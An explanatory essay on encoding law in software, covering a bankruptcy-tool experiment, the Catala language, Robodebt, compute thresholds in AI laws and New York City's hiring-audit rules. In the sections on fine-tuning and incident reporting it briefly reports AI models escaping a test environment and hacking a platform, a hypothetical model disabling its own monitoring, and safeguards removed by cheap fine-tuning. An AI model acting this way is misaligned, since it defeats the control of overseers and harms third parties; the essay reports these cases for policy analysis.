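Each mixed team included someone who understood the statute, but five of the six tools still got its structure wrong. The recordings show where the teams lost the statute's meaning.

The law students' own research was sound. Five of the six used professional legal databases to find court decisions, practice guides and the history of the provision. They also checked that later courts had not overruled the decisions they relied on. They did not misstate the law when they discussed it directly.

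They then had to explain it to a programmer, and spoken explanations worked badly. One law student said that if the user answered "yes" to the first question, the section applied and the tool could stop there. The programmer repeated this back as an instruction to go on to question two. After exchanges like this, five of the six teams switched to a written plan, usually an outline of questions with instructions for each answer. One law student drew a flowchart.

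The teams lost much of the meaning at this stage. Some outlines did not show where a path ended, so a programmer could not tell whether a "yes" should stop the program or lead to the next question. In several teams, the law student never wrote down what should happen when a person had more than one kind of debt. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so that person would never be asked about child support or student loans. Its author never explained this design, so it may reflect a misunderstanding of the law. Several other law students described the structure correctly aloud but left it out of the plan.

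The programmers treated the written plan as final. Some kept coding from the written version after their partner had changed the plan in conversation. In one team, the law student noticed during a demonstration that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool as it was. The code didn't always match the plan, however. The programmer working from the flowchart dropped some messages and connections and added others.

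Testing was the last chance to catch these errors, but in half of the mixed teams the law student did not take part. The programmers ran the tests while fixing bugs, so testing looked like technical work. When one law student heard that the programmer was about to check and debug the software, she or he laughed and said that this did not seem to need a lawyer. In another team, a test produced an error that did not reappear when the programmer reran the program with slightly different inputs. The programmer said the tool worked, and the law student agreed to submit it.

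### The mixed team that got the structure right

In the successful mixed team, each partner learned some of the other's work. The law student read aloud from court decisions, including one about an unemployed debtor with nerve damage from diabetes whose loans the court refused to discharge because she could still do sedentary work. The programmer asked about these cases, and the answers changed the program's design. The law student asked what each file did, and by the end was writing the plan as pseudocode, a rough version of the program built from "if" and "else if" statements.

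These conversations also cleared up a misunderstanding that could have damaged the tool. The programmer had planned twelve responses, one for each situation the statute creates. A debtor may or may not have fraud debts, may or may not owe support, and may have no education debt, education debt with undue hardship, or education debt without it, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 combinations. The law student wanted fewer responses, to save typing. The programmer explained that nobody had to type twelve messages, because the code could assemble each one from separate pieces of advice. The finished tool did this, and so covered every combination.

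But this team was one of the five that made the hardship test too strict. The mixed team that left hardship to a lawyer built a tool with the wrong structure, and no programmer-only team used either judicial test. None of the fifteen tools therefore had both the right structure and a faithful treatment of "undue hardship".

Participants did not notice the errors in their own tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website. Fifteen computer scientists but no law students agreed that court clerks without legal training could use the tool to decide cases and record its output as the official outcome. The two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners both rejected this use. One was in the successful team. The other had listened to more than twenty minutes of explanation but still built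 a tool with the wrong structure, so a good explanation may make a programmer more cautious even if the program is still wrong.

The participants were students who had never worked together, finished in an afternoon, and did not have to write systematic tests. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of legal hackathons and small nonprofits, and warn against applying the results to companies that have refined tax software for decades. The sample is also too small to show whether having a lawyer makes a team more likely to get the structure right, since one success in six and one in nine are practically the same. Every team finished early, so lack of time does not explain the failures. The recordings are better evidence than the success rates because they show how a team can read the law correctly and still write code that doesn't reflect it.

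### Catala: the law and its code in one document

Professionals have trouble with the same handover. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) found that French government agencies always have lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, which programmers then turn into code, often without ever looking at the statute. In interviews at one large agency, they learned that the specification was often ambiguous, that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers, and that tight budgets limited the number and quality of the lawyers' test cases. In a later *Catala* paper, Merigoux and Huttner (2022) point out that agencies cannot leave tax and benefit laws uncoded, because these laws require millions of individual decisions.

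Merigoux and colleagues built the programming language Catala with the help of lawyers at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. Catala replaces the separate specification with a single document that contains the full text of the law, with each paragraph followed by its code. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer observes and reviews it. When a legislature amends a paragraph, the programmer can see which code to change.

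Most programming languages make this arrangement awkward because programmers usually list the special cases first and the general case last, while a statute states the general rule and then modifies it, sometimes several pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller has owned it and lived in it for at least two of the past five years. The next subsection limits the exemption to $250,000, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet certain conditions.

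Catala handles this with default logic, a form of reasoning in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. Each value in a program has the form

⟨ exception₁, …, exceptionₙ | condition : result ⟩

The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses that exception's result. If none applies and the condition is true, it uses the default result. If two exceptions apply, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. An exception can have its own exceptions. For the home sale, the default limit is $250,000 and the couple's limit of $500,000 is an exception. A couple with a profit of $400,000 would owe tax on $150,000 under the default and on nothing under the exception.

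The language also requires programmers to make some choices explicit. It cannot express "two years" as a length of time, so the programmer must give a number of days. For Section 121 that number is 730, because a tax regulation treats a year as 365 days. The programmer must also list the people, things and facts involved before writing any calculation. With the bankruptcy statute, this step would raise the question of whether "fraud" describes a debtor or a single debt. That might have prevented some of the structural errors, though only a test could show it.

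Catala would not have helped with "undue hardship", because the phrase would be a yes-or-no input that somebody else has to fill in. Its designers intend the language for laws that amount to calculations, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, not laws that call for judgement. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, adds that the meaning of a law is rarely all in one document. The Brunner test comes from a court decision, so a programmer who worked only from the text of section 523(a) would miss it. Courts also change their interpretations, and somebody then has to update the code even though the text of the statute has not changed.

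### Whether lawyers can check the code

Catala's approach depends on lawyers being able to review code they did not write. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 graduate law students in Paris who had never programmed. After a short introduction, the students spent ten minutes reading the Catala version of the start of Section 121 and answered questions about it. They then questioned the researchers for fifteen minutes and answered again. Their answers became much more positive in the second round, and most of the confusion seems to have come from unfamiliarity.

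The researchers had planted a bug in the code by swapping "at most" and "at least" in a comparison. In the second round, seven students certified that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of them had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, though they acknowledge that the study lacked scientific rigour. The result is worrying for anyone who wants a lawyer to sign off on a program, because the other five certified code with a serious error in it. The students were reading foreign tax law, which may have made the task harder.

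Running the program makes it easy to find a reversed comparison, which is hard to see in the code. If the bug affects the ownership test, someone who has lived in a home for all five years will fail it. Other errors are easier to find by reading. When the researchers coded France's family benefits, their program agreed with the official online simulator on every case they compared. Only when they read the simulator's source code did they find that it wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories. None of the test cases had included such a family. The simulator's maintainers then corrected the error.

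Software can help fill such gaps. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2025) presents a program that runs Catala code, records which conditions led to the result, and works out new inputs that would send the code down a different path. The program produced hundreds of thousands of test cases for France's housing benefits and a section of US tax law, covering every branch of the code. The researchers also adapted it to make the cases understandable to lawyers. Someone with legal knowledge still has to determine the right answer for each case, and nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of them, so choosing which cases to review matters as much as covering every branch.

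Catala's compiler translates Catala into ordinary program code, and Merigoux and colleagues have also proved mathematically that the compiler's core preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote. The proof rules out one source of error, but programmers can still misunderstand the law, which was the main problem in the bankruptcy experiment.

So far Catala's best-documented uses are demonstrations. Besides the French benefits, they cover parts of French inheritance law, Polish tax law and Hawaii's motor vehicle code. The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121. The project won a French prize for interdisciplinary science in 2026, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*. The language has reached version 1.0.0. Its download page, OCaml's *package catala*, still describes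 it as a research project with an unstable compiler, but that wording may be old.

### Dividing the work

The bankruptcy experiment and Catala suggest how lawyers and programmers should divide the work. Lawyers should work out what each provision means, which includes reading court decisions and checking that they are still good law. A programmer who searches for a definition may well find one from the wrong area of law. Lawyers should also mark the terms that are standards and say who will decide them. Programmers should choose the data structures, write and maintain the code, and list the combinations of facts that the program could meet. The law students tended to overlook combinations, perhaps because a lawyer usually advises one client at a time.

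Lawyers and programmers both need to work on the specification and the tests. In a 2021 COHUBICOL seminar abstract, Merigoux separates the question of whether legal reasoning can become a set of requirements from whether the code meets them. In five of the mixed teams, one partner handled the requirements and the other handled the code, and nobody checked that the two matched. For the bankruptcy tool, an engineer could have listed the twelve situations, and a law student could have written the correct advice for each without reading any code.

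The lawyer should write these answers before seeing the tool. One programmer in the experiment suggested instead that a lawyer check each of the "10 or so" outcomes his program could produce. That would catch false statements but could miss omissions. For example, if a tool stops when the user reports child support, its message about child support may be accurate, but a reviewer who reads only that message won't see that the tool never mentioned the user's student loans.

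Neither profession has the authority to make the law stricter. A law student replaced "a minimal standard of living" with the poverty line because the original standard seemed impossible to code, but this substitution changes who gets relief. The team should have taken that choice to whoever is responsible for the rule, or left the question to a person, as one of the mixed teams did.

### Robodebt

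A lawyer's correct reading of the law has little effect if the people in charge ignore it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose that someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would assign this person A$1,000 in every fortnight and produce a debt for the months without work. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis, and a royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Escher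 and colleagues review research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money, and that finds the developers could have used standards that lawyers and officials had presented to them. Testing the code against its specification would not have exposed the problem, because the code did the arithmetic correctly and the unlawful step was in the specification.

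## Training-compute thresholds in AI laws

Several AI laws set a numerical threshold in the statute itself to determine which models carry the heaviest duties. This leaves implementers less discretion on that question than in Robodebt, where officials devised a calculation that the legislation did not support. The threshold is for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A developer takes on extra duties whenever its model exceeds the threshold, so the test is deterministic.

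### The lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To make this standard easier to apply, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

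The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how these provisions work in practice. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue test. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

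New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that enforcement starts in January 2027 and that universities doing academic research are exempt. Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

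| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time limit for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

### Estimating the compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

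C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore uses about

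6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than three times the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so applying the formula to their total parameter count overestimates their training compute.

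A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it. At this rate, 10,000 chips would take about twelve weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

An automated check can compare training compute with the threshold exactly, but the compute figure is an estimate. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

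Applying a threshold also requires deciding which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which is itself a standard rather than a fixed rule. Its examples settle some cases. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing, failed experiments and the training of reward models (which score another model's answers during training) don't count.

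Providers must estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking compute, because later training could take the model over it.

### Fine-tuning and modified models

Developers keep training models after the main run, for example by fine-tuning them on specialised data. When the original provider does this, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. A model first trained with 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ after another 2 × 10²⁴.

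A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company can therefore face a much lower threshold because the original developer kept its figures secret.

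The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. It set the threshold relative to the original model because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

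The American laws also add up compute across stages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both count the original training together with any fine-tuning or modification. This is clear when one company does all the work. But suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model's total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and neither company used 10²⁶ itself. One could also argue that the second company's total includes the original run, because the definition of a frontier model counts it. The speed-limit programmers had a similar problem, since they were given a specific number but not the unit to apply it to.

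### Compute as a proxy for dangerous capability

Legislators set training-compute thresholds because they worry about models that could help somebody build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape their developer's control, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

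Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If they halved it every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many. The compute used to develop those methods does not count toward the threshold, since the Commission excludes exploratory projects that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

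Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, allows a bigger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the small model takes about 3.6 × 10²³. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the European threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the larger model don't count, although much of the small model's ability comes from them. The original RAISE Act separately covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq. The amended definition dropped that test.

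Models can also gain ability after training by reasoning for longer before they answer. The reinforcement learning that teaches them to do this counts towards the training-compute total in both Europe and California, but the compute used to answer users does not. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall. These figures measure hardware rather than danger, but they suggest that a measure limited to training compute will miss a growing share of what makes systems capable.

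The thresholds apply to single models, while many products combine several. Four models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, could share a task without any of them exceeding the European threshold. If the developer merged their parameters into one model, the Commission would add up their compute, and the total of 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed it. In New York, a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The developers of the underlying models may still have duties, but they may know little about the combined system.

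These failures all cause the threshold to miss models it should cover. It also covers models it shouldn't, because a developer can spend 10²⁵ operations training a mediocre model, and a model that was near the frontier in 2023 can fall far behind while its training compute stays the same.

### How many models cross each line

The European threshold no longer covers just a small group of models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Far fewer have passed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring counted a handful in 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research group Epoch AI also projects over 200 by 2030 and warns that regulators may then find that threshold hard to use.

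Outsiders cannot count training compute exactly, because leading developers often keep it secret. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, based on remarks about what the model cost, but considers anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ possible. Even the low end is above the European threshold. For Claude Opus 4, the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so an outsider cannot tell whether it crossed the American threshold. These laws rely first on the developer's own figures.

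SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the answer. In Europe, the Commission itself can change the threshold. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

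Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If the aim is to supervise the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, the threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. But a model that could help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also drop some that are as dangerous as before.

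### The case for a compute threshold

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that developers can tell before training whether a model will exceed one, because they have to reserve chips and plan large training runs in advance. Tests of dangerous capabilities need at least a partly trained model. A regulator who waits for the results may learn of a dangerous model only after the developer has finished it, when someone could already have stolen or misused it.

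Compute is also easy to estimate, and one figure reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. A small company can confirm in minutes that it is far below the threshold, without paying for safety evaluations to prove that the law doesn't apply to it. Kaplow saw the same advantage in rules generally. A developer could also make a model perform badly on a capability test, but can lower an accurately reported compute figure only by training less or shifting the work to operations that don't count. Distillation does the latter, so the choice of which operations to count matters a great deal.

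Defenders also present the threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Its false negatives matter most, because nobody re-examines the models it misses. California's legislators accepted this risk knowingly. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until then, SB 53 gives no official the power to extend its rules to a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The first-filter defence is therefore stronger for the AI Act, which provides for further examination of models both above and below its threshold.

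### Contesting the presumption and designating other models

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, forecasts of the finished model's performance and design details. The Commission then assesses whether this evidence "manifestly" calls into question the presumption based on training compute, and considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

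A provider cannot avoid the extra duties by pointing to its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep managing. The duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument against them, and end if the Commission accepts it. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

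The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's parameters, data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that performs like the much larger model it was distilled from. Starting six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

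The Commission uses a similar combination to decide the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose. It normally applies an indicative test, which a model passes if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. In exceptional cases, a judgement about the model's capability overrides the result. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech passes the test, but the guidelines say it is not general-purpose because it does just one task.

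This backstop works only if somebody notices the exceptions. Providers must report models above the threshold, but nobody has to report that a model below it is unusually dangerous. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine providers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With tens of models above the threshold to supervise, the unit will have limited time to search for dangerous ones below it.

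### Reporting incidents

Once a model is covered, its developer has to report certain incidents, and the American laws set deadlines in hours or days. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A program can check these limits by subtracting the time of discovery from the time of the report. It can't check Article 55 of the AI Act this way, because that article requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

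Even under the American laws, someone has to tell the program when the reporting period began. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday suggesting that a model switched off its own monitoring. The safety team confirms this on Wednesday, and on Friday the lawyers conclude that it was a critical safety incident. The report is due the following Monday if the period began with the lawyers' conclusion, or on Saturday if it began with the safety team's confirmation. If the first logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the report was due on Thursday, a day before the lawyers reached their conclusion.

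New York's text joins the two starting points with "or" without specifying which one prevails. A programmer should use the earlier one, because otherwise a developer could gain time by delaying its determination. Illinois avoids this problem by using only reasonable belief, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but someone still has to decide when a belief became reasonable.

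It is harder still to decide whether an event counts. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

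Some of these conditions, such as whether anyone died, are easy to check after the event. They can also make the reporting duty surprisingly narrow. The theft of a leading model's weights does not qualify under the first heading if nobody has yet been hurt. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" again for its whistleblower protections, and the first heading of that definition includes damage to property. A program that used the wrong definition would give the wrong answer about what to report.

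The definition of catastrophic risk also contains figures: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the fourth heading can apply even if no such harm has happened, so someone has to judge whether a model's deception made it materially more likely.

OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models went beyond their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, the break-in could count as a critical safety incident in California only under the fourth heading. A reviewer would have to decide whether the models deceived OpenAI or only exceeded their permissions, whether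 a test of hacking skill is "designed to elicit" such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer can still automate part of this work with software that starts timing at the first alert, preserves the logs and warns reviewers as each deadline approaches. Reviewers who are still unsure when the 72 hours are nearly over can file a short report and correct it later, because all three states allow amendments.

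## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 uses a number as a proxy for discrimination, much as AI laws use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and is meant to expose tools that discriminate. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

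An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

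The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to work out what a bias audit should contain. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. After two drafts and two public hearings, the department chose a simple calculation.

### From discrimination to a ratio

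NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 80 men and 30 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 48 men and 12 women. The selection rates are 48/80, or 60%, for men and 12/30, or 40%, for women. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 40/60, or 0.67.

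The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The combinations can reveal differences that don't appear when sex and race are measured separately. For example, a tool might select 60 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 Black women and 60 of 100 Black men. Every ratio for sex alone or race alone is 1, but Black women and white men each have a ratio of 0.67.

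Some tools score candidates without selecting any. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

People usually compare impact ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the four-fifths guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the women's ratio of 0.67 would count as a warning. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

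An employer can have a low ratio without breaking the law, because US law generally allows a selection method with unequal results if the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer can also have a high ratio and still discriminate, because rejecting one woman for being a woman is discrimination no matter how many other women got interviews.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws might forbid its use. A fixed rule that enforces Local Law 144 could therefore block a tool because its audit is thirteen months old, but not because the audit shows a large disparity.

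### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio takes no account of sample size. In the example with 30 women, selecting three more of them would have raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.83. By a standard statistical test, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least as wide as the original about 6% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but the ratio would still be 0.67. A tool that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the guideline, although chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

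Many groups are much smaller. In another of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. This exemption avoids some meaningless figures, but Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often had no ratio for Pacific Islander or Native American applicants.

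Applicants can also decline to state their race or sex. The auditor reports how many did so but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 12/50, or 24%, and their ratio would fall to 0.40. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 32/50, or 64%, which is higher than the men's.

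In the published audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

For tools that score candidates, the median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

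The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool's criteria relate to the job. One warehouse might reject applicants who can't lift 25 kilograms, while another might favour those who list a particular sport on their CVs. Both could have a ratio of 0.67 for women, but the lifting requirement would be much easier to defend.

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have perfect ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law. Age would be easy to add where employers know it. Disability would be harder to add because many applicants don't disclose their disabilities, and a single selection rate would combine people with very different conditions.

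### How auditors applied the formula

Auditors interpreted even this short formula differently. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the department's definition because it divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

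The department itself made a mistake in one of its examples. It gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.97, but lists rates of 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The rate for the whole group can't be higher than both. Combining the counts for men and women gives a rate of 43.5% and a ratio of 0.84. A few lines of code comparing the tables would have caught the error.

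Auditors also have some freedom to choose their data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may exclude particular periods if they disclose this. They may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the ratio on an employer's website may reflect very few of its own applicants.

An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show anything about how the tool treats applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to run the tests the law requires. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* lists data reliability among the problems they met.

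### Which tools the law covers

Nobody has to calculate a ratio unless the law covers the tool. The statute's definition, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes, includes only tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That phrase is a standard, and the department tried to turn it into a rule. Under its definition, a tool qualifies if the employer does any of the following:

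- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

Suppose an employer gives an automated tool's CV score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. The law covers the tool. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the score still counts for 35%.

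Many employers have no fixed weights. A recruiter may see a score beside each CV without knowing how much it influenced the decision. Another recruiter with 2,000 applications may sort them by score and read only the top 100. Even if company policy requires a human to make every decision, the other 1,900 applicants are ruled out by score alone.

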